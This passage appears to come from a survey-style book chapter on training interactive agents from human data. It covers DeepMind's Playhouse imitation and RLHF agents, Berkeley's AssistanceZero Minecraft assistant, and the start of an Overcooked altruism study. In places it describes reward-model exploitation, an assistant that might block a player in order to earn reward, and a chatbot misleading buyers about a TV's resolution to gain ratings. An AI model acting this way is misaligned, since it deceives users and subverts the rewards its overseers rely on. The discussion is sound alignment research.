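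The agent had therefore learned "orange" and "duck" separately and could combine them. This is good evidence of generalisation, but of an easy kind, because both properties are visible. Applying a value to a new case often depends on things that are not visible, such as whether a toy belongs to someone who would be upset to lose it, and the toys in the Playroom had no owners.

### Predicting people is different from doing what they ask

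Agents trained with the discriminator were better at the tasks than agents trained only by cloning, but worse at predicting people's actions in new recordings. The team therefore could not rely on prediction accuracy, which cloning optimizes, to pick the best agent.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) attributes the mismatch to the way cloning weights every step equally, including the many in which the player does nothing. In a 450-step task, an agent could predict 449 steps correctly and still fail every time because it never closes its hand. Across the team's agents, prediction scores had a rank correlation of only 0.46 with people's judgements in live play (1 would mean that both ranked the agents in the same order). The automatic tests did somewhat better, at 0.64.

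Live judgements are also biased. People tended to give easier instructions to less competent agents, which slightly inflated those agents' success rates.

The mismatch matters beyond DeepMind's choice of tests, because a rare considerate act can be missed among hundreds of routine movements as easily as a single grasp. A player may stop only once an hour to pick up something their partner has dropped, and an agent that never did this would still predict that player's actions almost perfectly.

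### The 2021 agent

The team's next agent, described in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), was simpler to train and more capable. The team dropped the discriminator, the practice sessions and all inside information from the simulator, but kept cloning and language matching. They trained the agent only as a solver. It planned eight movements at a time instead of one, which helped considerably, though the team wasn't sure why.

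It also had far more data to learn from, with 2.94 years of play recorded in five-minute sessions of about four instructions each. Some setters could now make up their own tasks, within limits. One asked the solver to use any object to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that the ball rolled near the clock.

*Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that its agent succeeded with people a little over 70% of the time. The abstract gives the success rate as 75% because it compares the agent with people in the same role, and the agent succeeded 75% as often as they did. The result is still a clear improvement on the previous year's 59%, although the rooms, the tasks and the way of judging had all changed.

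The people in this test were "non-adversarial", meaning they did not look for weaknesses or try to get the agent to misbehave. This is a reasonable way to measure helpfulness in ordinary use, but it leaves out the most informative cases for judging values. An agent that does whatever it is told looks the same as a considerate one until somebody asks for something inconsiderate.

The agent could not follow instructions containing words that were new to it, but it learned them quickly. The recordings did not include the verb "to clear", as in clearing a table, yet after about an hour of demonstrations the agent could do it nearly as well as it ever would. Learning to handle and describe a new object, a drum, took less than 12 hours. The researchers also saw the agent tidy a room and ask a question when an instruction was ambiguous, but the paper does not report how often it asked or whether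 it asked at the right moments.

Cloning has since grown in scale. *NitroGen* (2026) applied it to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, and the resulting agent could fight, jump between platforms and explore, even in games it had not seen. DeepMind's own *SIMA 2* (2025) builds on the language model Gemini, so it does not have to learn basic concepts, such as what a duck is, from scratch. These agents are far more skilled than the ones in the Playhouse, but their reported tests again mostly measure skill.

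### What imitation conveys about people's intentions

Agents that imitate people learn many things that nobody states. The recordings show how close people put things when someone says "near", how high they lift a toy, and which of two mugs they take when either would do. An agent that copies these habits fills in some of the gaps in a request as a person would, which is an advantage over a hand-written reward.

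The recordings leave out people's reasons, as in the example of the cup on the coaster. An agent trained to imitate players who walk around a toy on the floor will do the same, whether the players were protecting the toy or it was just in their way.

Hidden knowledge causes a subtler problem, which Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who watches the expert choose box 1 can be certain that the prize is there. Now suppose that an agent imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is. It picks each box half the time, as the expert did on average. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain of finding the prize, although the chance is only one half:

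- after watching the expert choose box 1, P(prize in box 1) = 1
- after choosing box 1 itself, P(prize in box 1) should still be ½

The remedy is for the agent to learn from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them. In the Playhouse, a player who has just seen a teddy in the pantry will go straight there when someone asks for it. An agent that copies this may go to the pantry without having seen the teddy, then act as though it must be there. Ortega and colleagues note that the problem is smaller when the agent can observe what the expert knew. An instruction in the chat window gives the agent much of what the human solver knew about the task, so the error probably affects mainly what the instruction leaves out, which usually includes people's reasons.

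The recordings also mostly showed people obeying, because a solver's job was to do as the setter asked. The agents therefore had little chance to learn when a person would refuse, object or suggest something better.

Finally, imitation copies people's mistakes along with their skills. The players misspelled words, fumbled objects and lost concentration, and raters marked about one in 15 of their attempts to follow an instruction as a failure. Cloning treats those failures as examples to follow. The discriminator doesn't reliably filter them out, because a clumsy movement can look as human as a careful one. If its training had worked perfectly, the agent would have been indistinguishable from the players, D would have been 0.5 everywhere, and every step would have earned the same reward of 0.69, so the reward would no longer have favoured any behaviour over another. For the agent to do better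 than the people it copied, somebody had to tell it which of their actions were worth copying, and DeepMind used human judges for that.

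## DeepMind's Playhouse, part two: improving the agent with human judgements

In 2022 DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team asked people to watch recordings of the imitation agent and mark where it made progress on an instruction and where it went wrong. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how the team turned those marks into a reward:

1. People play as setters, with the imitation agent as their solver.
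2. Raters watch the recordings and mark moments of progress or regression.
3. A reward model learns from the marks to score how well an episode is going.
4. The agent practises in the Playhouse and earns reward whenever that score rises.

### What the raters marked

The raters saw each episode from the solver's viewpoint, with the conversation alongside, and could skip back and forth. They placed a positive mark when the solver completed an instruction or came closer to completing it, and a negative mark when it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. In an example from DeepMind's guidelines, the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Raters were to mark picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as positive. They were to mark picking up any other object, wandering into a different room and knocking things over as negative.

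Raters also marked what the solver said, counting wrong answers as negative and relevant questions, such as which of two balls the setter meant, as positive. Because they worked from recordings, they could place a mark at the moment something happened, without the reaction delay that TAMER had to allow for.

Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 for each five-minute episode. If every episode ran its full length, they watched about three and a half years of play. Most episodes had only one rater.

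Some recordings showed people playing with each other. In others, a second person watched the agent, took control when it failed, finished the task and handed control back. Raters of those episodes saw a mistake followed by its correction.

### Why compare moments within one episode

Developers of language models often show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. Such comparisons are difficult in the Playhouse, where one episode might involve lining up yellow fruit in the living room and another counting candles in the bedroom. The team could have started two episodes in the same room with the same request, but the two would soon have diverged. With a physical robot, somebody would also have to put everything back between attempts.

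The rater compares moments a few seconds apart in the same episode, so the room and the instruction stay the same. If the agent drops a tissue roll on the way to the bathtub, the rater can see that things have just got worse without judging the whole episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls these judgements inter-temporal preferences and credits DeepMind's team with introducing them.

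The team's reward model, the *inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model*, gives each moment a utility U, based on everything the solver has seen and read so far. The probability that a person prefers a later moment to an earlier one is

P(later preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(later) − U(earlier)]))

This is Jeon, Milli and Dragan's choice formula with two options and β = 1. Suppose the utility is 0.2 while the agent stands beside a cup it has been asked to fetch, and 1.0 once it has picked the cup up. The difference is 0.8, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) ≈ 0.69. If a rater placed a positive mark between the two moments, training widens the gap and raises the probability. Training on a negative mark shrinks the gap and can eventually reverse it.

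Training uses any two moments in an episode unless both kinds of mark fall between them. If there are no marks between the two moments, a penalty proportional to (U(later) − U(earlier))² pulls their utilities together. An unmarked stretch is therefore treated as if little changed, whereas TAMER learned nothing from the absence of feedback. This makes sense when the agent is walking across the carpet, but a mistake the rater missed is also treated as harmless.

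Raters had no way to mark one mistake as worse than another, so the size of a gap in utility reflects how consistently they marked that kind of event, not how much they cared about it. If raters always marked both knocking over a lamp and wandering into the wrong room, the two mistakes would lower the utility by similar amounts, even if the setter minded one far more.

The reward model started as a copy of the imitation agent's network, so it could already recognise objects and words. The team also created artificial failures by swapping instructions between episodes, so that fetching a tissue roll might be paired with a request to lift a boat. In one new recording, where the setter had asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it grabbed a red one. In another, the team replaced the agent's correct answers with wrong ones, and the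 reward became negative, though less so for plausible wrong answers than for nonsense.

### Rewarding changes in utility

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r = U(next) − U(now)

Suppose the agent picks up the cup, drops it and picks it up again. A dropped cup might have a utility of 0.5, because the agent is at least standing next to it and facing it.

| Moment | Utility | Reward | Total so far |
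|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands beside the cup | 0.2 | – | 0 |
| It picks the cup up | 1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| It drops the cup | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| It picks the cup up again | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |

After the drop, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which is the final utility minus the starting one (0.5 − 0.2). The utilities in between always cancel out. An agent that dropped the cup and recovered it a hundred times would still earn 0.8, the same as an agent that picked it up once and held on. If the agent earned 0.5 for each recovery and lost nothing for each drop, it would earn another 50.

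Returning to the same utility therefore earns nothing, so the agent has no incentive to repeat a loop for praise. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) derives a similar result for an agent finding its way to a goal. A naive progress bonus builds up each time the agent repeats a loop, while a reward based on differences adds almost nothing.

The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count in full. DeepMind's agent had a discount factor of 0.96, so recovering a dropped cup and dropping it again one step later is worth 0.5 − 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.02. Recovering it and holding on to it is worth 0.5, so the agent still has no reason to let go.

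*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard version of this reward, γU(next) − U(now). No policy can increase its discounted total of this reward by looping. Designers usually add it to an existing reward to speed up learning without changing the goal. The Playhouse agent had no other reward, so the changes in utility also had to define its goal.

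A more serious weakness is that the utility depends on the whole history of the episode, so putting the cup back where it was may not return the utility to its old value. If raters often marked pick-ups but overlooked drops, the reward model could learn to raise the utility a little each time the agent repeated the cycle, which would reward looping. Preventing this depends on raters noticing losses as reliably as gains, but many people who trained earlier agents gave more praise than blame. The team reports no such loops.

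DeepMind also tried using the marks more directly as reward. A different model predicted where raters would place marks, and the agent received +1 or −1 for each predicted mark. This agent did better than one trained by imitation alone but clearly worse than the one rewarded for changes in utility.

DeepMind did not test its method against comparisons of whole episodes, but robotics researchers have since studied both approaches. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the example of a robot that drops a cup on its way to a shelf. Nobody can say exactly how far along the robot is after the drop, but it is clearly less far along than it was just before. In simulated tasks, adding comparisons of moments before and after a change like this to a reward model based on elapsed time improved robots' learning more than adding preferences between whole attempts did.

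In *Robometer*, however, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons between attempts improved a reward model that had previously learned only from progress within each attempt. Many of these comparisons were between a success and a failure at the same instruction, which are much easier to compare than two unrelated Playhouse episodes. Comparisons within and between attempts may therefore work best together.

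### Practising with replayed setters

Reinforcement learning needed far more practice than people could supply live, so the team replayed recordings of human setters, as it had in 2020. The agent started from the imitation policy and kept training on human play alongside the new reward. Its reward rose by similar amounts in episodes kept out of training, so it had not simply memorised the ones it practised on.

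A replayed setter can't respond, so an agent that asks which ball the setter means may earn reward for the question but can't learn how to use the answer. The team also trained solvers with agents that had learned to imitate setters and could respond. These solvers did as well in live play as those trained with replayed setters, but worse on difficult test scenarios.

### Results with people

In live play, people judged the improved agent successful 89% of the time, which is about 93% of the success rate of people in the same role. The 2021 imitation agent's rate was a little over 70%. The new agent also finished tasks sooner, and it improved more at instructions that required movement than at answering questions. Live scores probably understate the improvement, since people tend to give easier instructions to weaker agents.

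The team tested every agent on the same 162 scenarios, taken from recorded episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. The requests ranged from lifting a boat to building a tower from books in the living room. The program replayed the start of each recording and then let the agent take over. Each agent attempted every scenario ten times, and raters judged the results from video. The agent trained on human judgements did clearly better than the imitation agent, and also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many adjustable weights.

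Such tests predict performance in live play fairly well. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, an earlier set of scenarios ranked agents much as live players did, with a rank correlation of 0.81, well above that of the automatic tests. But the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, so the scenarios can't test a real conversation.

### Why programmed rewards carried over poorly

The agent trained with programmed rewards did well on the six automatic tests it had practised but poorly on the 162 scenarios. The agent trained on human judgements improved on both. It succeeded about twice as often as the imitation agent at placing objects next to each other, although it had never received that test's reward.

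The team's explanation is that six tasks did not prepare the agent well for the variety of things people ask for. In one scenario, the agent had to put "the object which is used to dry next to sitting object", an instruction that would be hard to check with a program.

Programmed checks also need exact rules for things that people leave vague. A check for lifting needs a minimum height, which should probably be lower for a table than for a mug. A check for colours may reject "cyan" because the programmed answer is "blue". According to *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, correcting the rule for one counting test changed scores by up to 30%. An agent trained on a faulty rule would learn the rule's errors as well as the skill.

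The two agents differed in the requests they practised as well as in who judged them. One practised six kinds of request in fixed wording, while the other practised requests that people had made up. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from human judgement and how much from more varied practice. The two are hard to separate in the Playhouse because nobody can program a check for every request that people might invent.

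### Keeping the reward model up to date

The raters had judged only what people and the existing agents did. As reinforcement learning changes the agent's behaviour, the agent gets into situations that nobody has judged, and the reward model's scores become less reliable there. DeepMind's team describes the model as "local" for this reason. An agent that keeps training on these scores may learn to exploit the model's errors, so people have to judge the new behaviour too.

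The team tested this cycle on building towers. In 55,000 episodes, people asked the imitation agent to build towers from particular objects or in particular places. After raters marked these episodes, the team trained a reward model and a new agent. People then played another 66,000 episodes with that agent, and the team repeated the training on the combined data. DeepMind reports success rates of 28% for the imitation agent, 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for people.

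The agent therefore outperformed the average human player, but that is a modest standard. On the earlier set of scenarios, the average person scored about 73%, while experts scored close to 100%. Some players handled the controls clumsily, and some raters failed other people's attempts over minor faults. The second-round agent was probably no better than a person practised at building towers.

Two rounds are also too few to show how long the gains would last. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small language models, using a larger model in place of human raters. Most of their methods gained little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. The best results came from combining the data from all rounds and restarting each round from the original policy, both of which DeepMind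 had done in its tower-building experiment.

### Short-sighted judgements

Raters can judge a small step more easily than its place in a long plan. DeepMind's team warns that an agent may avoid an action that people have often marked as regression, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal. If a red ball blocks the way to the orange duck, the agent should move the ball first, but the guidelines count picking up anything other than the duck as a mistake.

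If the utility falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the agent picks up the ball, and rises to 1.0 when it later reaches the duck, the rewards are −0.3 and +0.8. They add up to +0.5, so moving the ball looks worthwhile. But the agent discounts later rewards. If it makes 3.75 decisions a second, as the 2021 agent did, and needs ten seconds to get from the ball to the duck, the sequence is worth

−0.3 + 0.96^37.5 × 0.8 ≈ −0.3 + 0.216 × 0.8 ≈ −0.13

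Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent leaves the ball where it is. Moving it would be worth more than 0 only if the agent could reach the duck within about six seconds. A higher discount factor would help here, because the total would then depend mainly on the starting and final utilities, but it wouldn't help if the raters misjudged the final state.

The raters could skip ahead, so they could have seen that moving the ball led to the duck before deciding how to mark the move. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much such hindsight can matter. They trained some shopping chatbots on ratings that a language model gave straight after a conversation, and others on ratings it gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. They then tested the chatbots on 200 people.

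Both chatbots scored about 3.7 out of 5 immediately after the conversation. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the average rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, and its regret rate was 64%. The other chatbot's rating stayed at 3.7, and its regret rate was 23%. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that a television had 8K resolution when it did not.

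Even in hindsight, a judge can assess only the consequences they see. A Playhouse episode ended after five minutes, and nobody lived in the house afterwards. If the agent left a toy where someone might later trip over it, a judge watching the recording would see that the agent had completed the instruction but wouldn't see anyone trip.

On longer tasks, errors can build up when a reward model infers overall progress from a chain of before-and-after comparisons, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) avoid human judgements by using a program to measure progress against a known correct solution and rewarding language-model agents for changes in that progress. This works for tasks such as repairing a database, but a request to tidy the living room has no single correct solution to measure against.

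### Success at an instruction, whatever the instruction

The raters judged whether the solver had done what the setter asked, not whether the setter should have asked for it. The 162 scenarios included requests to break a plate on the table and to throw a mirror out of the playroom. An agent would have to break the plate to pass the first of these. In training, a polite refusal would probably have earned a negative mark, because it brings the solver no closer to completing the instruction. Reinforcement learning on such marks would make a reluctant agent more obedient.

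The human judgements taught the agent some things that nobody had specified, such as what people accept as a tower or a row. These are preferences about how to carry out a request. The closest the guidelines came to a norm was the negative mark for knocking over other objects, so the solver had to take care of things the setter had not mentioned. DeepMind's researchers wrote that rule, and the raters applied it.

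People also did some of the moral screening before the agent was involved. When setters made up their own tasks for the 2021 agent's training data, the team required close monitoring for ethical concerns. This screening is sensible, but it leaves an agent with fewer examples of requests that a considerate person would refuse.

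## A Minecraft assistant that infers what the player is building

In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an assistant that, unlike the Playhouse agents, helps without being given instructions. It assists players in Minecraft, a game in which people build things out of blocks. It watches someone start a house, infers what the rest might look like, and helps build it. The training method comes from the *assistance game*, a theory of cooperation between people and machines.

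### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered the assistance game as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's. A person and an agent act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward:

r = R(*s*, person's action, agent's action; θ)

Here *s* is the situation and θ is what the person wants, such as the plan of a house. Only the person knows θ, but both players know how likely each possible θ was at the start. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest discounted total reward.

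An assistance game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the agent aims from the start to increase the person's reward, and learns only what that reward is. An agent that simply adopted the reward it inferred from watching someone make coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But making coffee as quickly as possible is a poor way to teach it, so a person who wanted help later would slow down and show the agent where the spare coffee is.

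Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why with an example about office supplies. A person makes two items, and then an agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If the person thinks only of their own two items, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The agent can tell from this that staples are worth more than paperclips, but not how much more. A staple's value averages 0.75 over all the possibilities that fit, so the agent makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the agent then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

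The person therefore has a reason to teach and the agent to learn, although nobody wrote a reward for either. DeepMind's raters had to mark relevant questions as good, but in an assistance game a question is worth asking whenever the likely improvement from the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

### The tower and the wall

Suppose a player is equally likely to be building a tower or a wall. The first block they place is one that 40% of tower-builders would start with but only 10% of wall-builders, so it is four times as likely if the goal is a tower. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's belief in the tower rises to

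P(tower | block) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

The assistant can now add a block that belongs only in the tower. The block earns +1 if the goal is a tower and −1 if it is a wall. Watching the player's move raised the block's expected value from 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A second equally informative block from the player would raise the assistant's belief that the goal is a tower to 0.94 and the expected value to 0.88.

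A block with a probability *p* of being right has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, so the assistant should wait if no block has a better than even chance of being right. But if it waits until it is certain, the player may finish the tower before it can help.

The assistant could also ask the player what they are building. With ten tower blocks left to place and a belief of 0.8, it expects to earn 6 by going ahead and would earn 10 if it knew the goal, so an answer is worth up to 4. But if removing a wrong block is no more trouble for the player than answering a question, the assistant should place one block and see whether the player removes it. The player will have to correct it only one time in five, whereas a question interrupts them every time.

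*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) built this comparison into language-model assistants. When users could correct its answers, the assistant asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, while the other methods tested needed more. In a simulated kitchen, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% to 59% of those preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. All the users were language models, which may be more patient with questions than people are.

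Inferring a goal by watching can be slow when different goals begin the same way. A tower and a wall, for example, might both start with a row of stone. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) proposes that a robot should steer the person towards a point where their next move will reveal which goal they have. That may save time, but the robot also influences the behaviour it is trying to learn from.

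### Building from a plan the assistant can't see

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier ones had fewer than 20. The player and the assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, and each location holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. The goal is a house that someone designed in an earlier study. The player sees it as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant can't see it. Both gain a point when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

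The task is feasible because houses have a lot in common. If a player lays out a rectangle, the assistant can start digging a foundation inside it without any information about the windows.

PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, learned almost nothing. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it ended up placing few blocks or none. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but even the best version of PPO built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding the assistant this way is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

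The team's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. A neural network takes in everything that has happened in the session and predicts four things:

- which actions are promising for the assistant
- how much reward is still to come
- which kind of block the finished house has at each location
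- what the player will do next

The assistant then searches through possible futures. It tries out an action in simulation, draws a likely response from its predictions of the player, works out the resulting state of the grid, and continues from there. It can't look up the reward for a simulated action, because that depends on the hidden plan, so it averages over the possible plans:

expected reward = Σ P(plan | history) × reward under that plan

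As in the tower calculation, if the network gives a location an 80% chance of being brick and a 20% chance of being empty, placing a brick there is worth 0.6. After simulating many futures, the assistant takes the action the search favoured.

No computer could list 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all. These are enough to score a single block, because the reward for a block depends only on what belongs in its location.

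In tests with a simulated player and houses it had not seen in training, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the player's placing and breaking actions from 200 to 158. Turning off the search during these tests made no difference, so the search mattered mainly during training, when the network learned to choose the actions the search recommended.

### Comparisons with other assistants and with people

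Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants in ways that resemble the training of commercial language models. One learned to predict what a player would do next without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool predicts the next line, and acted when it was confident. The researchers then trained a copy of it to imitate an experienced Minecraft player who had acted as a human assistant. Each assistant worked with the same simulated player, which was more skilled than the one in the earlier test:

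| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of the human assistant, compared with DeepMind's years of recorded play. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with a simulated player. The comparison shows that AssistanceZero made much better use of a small amount of human data. Imitation might have done much better with thousands of recorded sessions.

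The team did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human judgements. They argue that single actions are too hard to judge, since more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements and nobody can say whether a step left was better than a step up. DeepMind's raters avoided this difficulty by marking moments of progress instead of single actions, so the same method may make the comparison possible in Minecraft.

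Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitator and with an expert human assistant. The researchers did not tell them which assistant was which. On a scale from 1 to 5, players rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1, the imitator at 1.7 and the human at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The group was small, but the gap between the two trained assistants is too large to attribute to chance.

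AssistanceZero's response to corrections impressed players most. In one session, which Laidlaw and colleagues show on video, it had built the stone walls one block too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant began to break the others. Nobody had programmed a rule about corrections. Breaking a block gives evidence about the player's plan, and the network had learned that walls are usually the same height all the way round.

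### The need for a model of the player

An assistant can learn from a player's actions only if it has some idea of why people act as they do. In the tower example, somebody had to supply the figures of 40% and 10%. AssistanceZero got the equivalent by practising with a simulated player, which Laidlaw and colleagues based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They tried several ways of building this player and checked each against real behaviour:

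| Simulated player | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is the average penalty per action, calculated as in behavioural cloning, on data from people playing alone. Players trained by reinforcement learning built much faster than people and in ways people didn't. The cloned player acted more like a person, but its small mistakes added up and slowed it down. Combining cloning with search gave a player that was lifelike and about as fast as a person, and training with this player seemed to produce the best assistants. Assistants that had trained with the two reinforcement-learning players did worst when they were paired with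 other simulated players.

An assistant can also learn bad habits from a poor model of the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that a language-model assistant practised with a simulated user that revealed more of its goal whenever the assistant asked if there was anything to add. The assistant soon asked little else, and this approach failed on harder tasks that needed precise questions.

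At worst, a mistaken model can make an assistant impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) work through a case in which a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A but can't say so, and the robot initially assigns a probability of only 0.2 to A.

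The person places a block at the side. The robot assumes that people build as if they were alone, so it reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this and someone who wanted B would do it half the time. Its belief in A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts its own block on top and spoils the shape. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of B. If the robot starts with a probability above two-thirds for the wrong shape, the person cannot prevent it from spoiling the right one.

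Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot treat the person's move as a signal. Someone who wanted B and knew the robot was watching would place the top block first, since only B needs it. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever it believed before. Signaling takes no extra effort, because the person has to place both blocks anyway and the order doesn't matter. But the robot will now misunderstand a person who wants B and starts at the side, unaware of the convention. Lazarski and Fisac reply that such a robot at least gives people more control over what it does. They tested the idea only in calculations, so it isn't yet known how quickly people would learn the convention.

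### Goals that are not on the list

The assistant also needs to know what the player might be building. If the player in the first example is building a bridge, an assistant that considers only towers and walls will divide all its belief between those two, and may become very confident in one of them. More evidence can't correct this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. AssistanceZero's predictions are more flexible, since they cover each location separately, but it learned to make them from examples of houses. The test houses were new to it but came from the same collection, so the results don't show how well it would help build a ship.

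Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that assistance games for language models could use a large set of written task descriptions as the possible goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would know the real task, an assistant that merely convinced the user it had succeeded would receive little reward.

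Other researchers have since let language models propose the goals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant writes down several guesses about what the user wants and revises them as the conversation goes on. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a model to produce such guesses by watching someone act, for instance as they lay a table, without anyone telling it the person's real goal. It earns a reward for guesses that explain what the person did:

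reward = Σ *q* × ln[P(actions | goal) × P(goal)] − Σ *q* ln *q*

Here *q* is the probability the model gives to each guess. For the tower and the wall, a model that puts 0.8 on the tower scores −1.39, while a model that is either certain of the tower or undecided scores −1.61. The model therefore scores best when it is exactly as confident as the evidence allows. This matters for timing, because an assistant may have to undo its work if it decides too early and is little use if it decides too late. Zhang and colleagues report that their model also helped people effectively in real time.

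These methods replace a fixed list with whatever a language model can generate, which is much broader but still depends on the model's assumptions about what people do and why. Theory has made less progress on open-ended goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. The person's preferences can change between rounds, but they have to come from a finite list. Over time, the two players are guaranteed close to 63% of the reward that the best pair of policies would have achieved, and the paper proves, under a standard assumption about computation, that no efficient method can guarantee more. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do.

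### From building plans to values

AssistanceZero learned to infer preferences within a fixed set of goals. In the study with real players, the researchers assigned each person a house, so the assistant inferred which blueprint was on the player's screen rather than what kind of house the player would have liked.

In principle, θ could represent a person's values instead of a blueprint, which is the larger problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind. But the training would have to change in several ways. AssistanceZero starts each session with a new plan and retains nothing about the player, so it would need to train with the same people repeatedly in many different situations.

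Training would also need another source of correct answers. In Minecraft, the researchers could check every prediction against the blueprint, but there is no equivalent record of a person's sense of fairness. *MindZero*'s method doesn't need correct answers, but its guesses could explain someone's behaviour well and still be wrong about their motives. The model of the player would also have to allow for people who are still working out what they want.

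*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that assistance games assume a person has a reward function, even though they allow for uncertainty about which one. If a person holds values that can't be weighed on a single scale, such as honesty and loyalty to a friend, then no θ describes them correctly, and an assistant could become increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

The game also has no other people in it. The assistant shares one player's reward, so it has no incentive to consider anyone else unless that player does. If the plan included a wall across a neighbour's doorway, AssistanceZero would earn +1 for each block of the wall.

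## Learning altruism from people playing Overcooked

Researchers at the University of Washington built a game in which players chose whether to give something up to help another player, a choice nobody faced in the Minecraft experiment. In *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), published in *PLOS One*, they recorded how often people helped, trained agents on the recordings, and then tested whether the agents would also be generous in a different situation. This experiment comes closer to teaching a value than the work on Cobot, which learned tastes in conversation, or the Playhouse agents, which learned to carry out requests.

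### Two unequal kitchens

The researchers adapted Overcooked, a commercial game in which players cook against the clock. In each 60-second round, two chefs work in separate kitchens and have separate scores. Each makes soup by putting three onions in a pot, and earns 10 points for every bowl delivered. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch an onion. The chef on the left can help by leaving onions on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but this leaves less time to make their own soup.

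Each participant played three rounds, the first and third in the easier kitchen and the second in the harder one. Participants didn't know that the other chef was a program. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, a random half of participants had a partner that left onions on the bridge for them, and the rest had one that never did.

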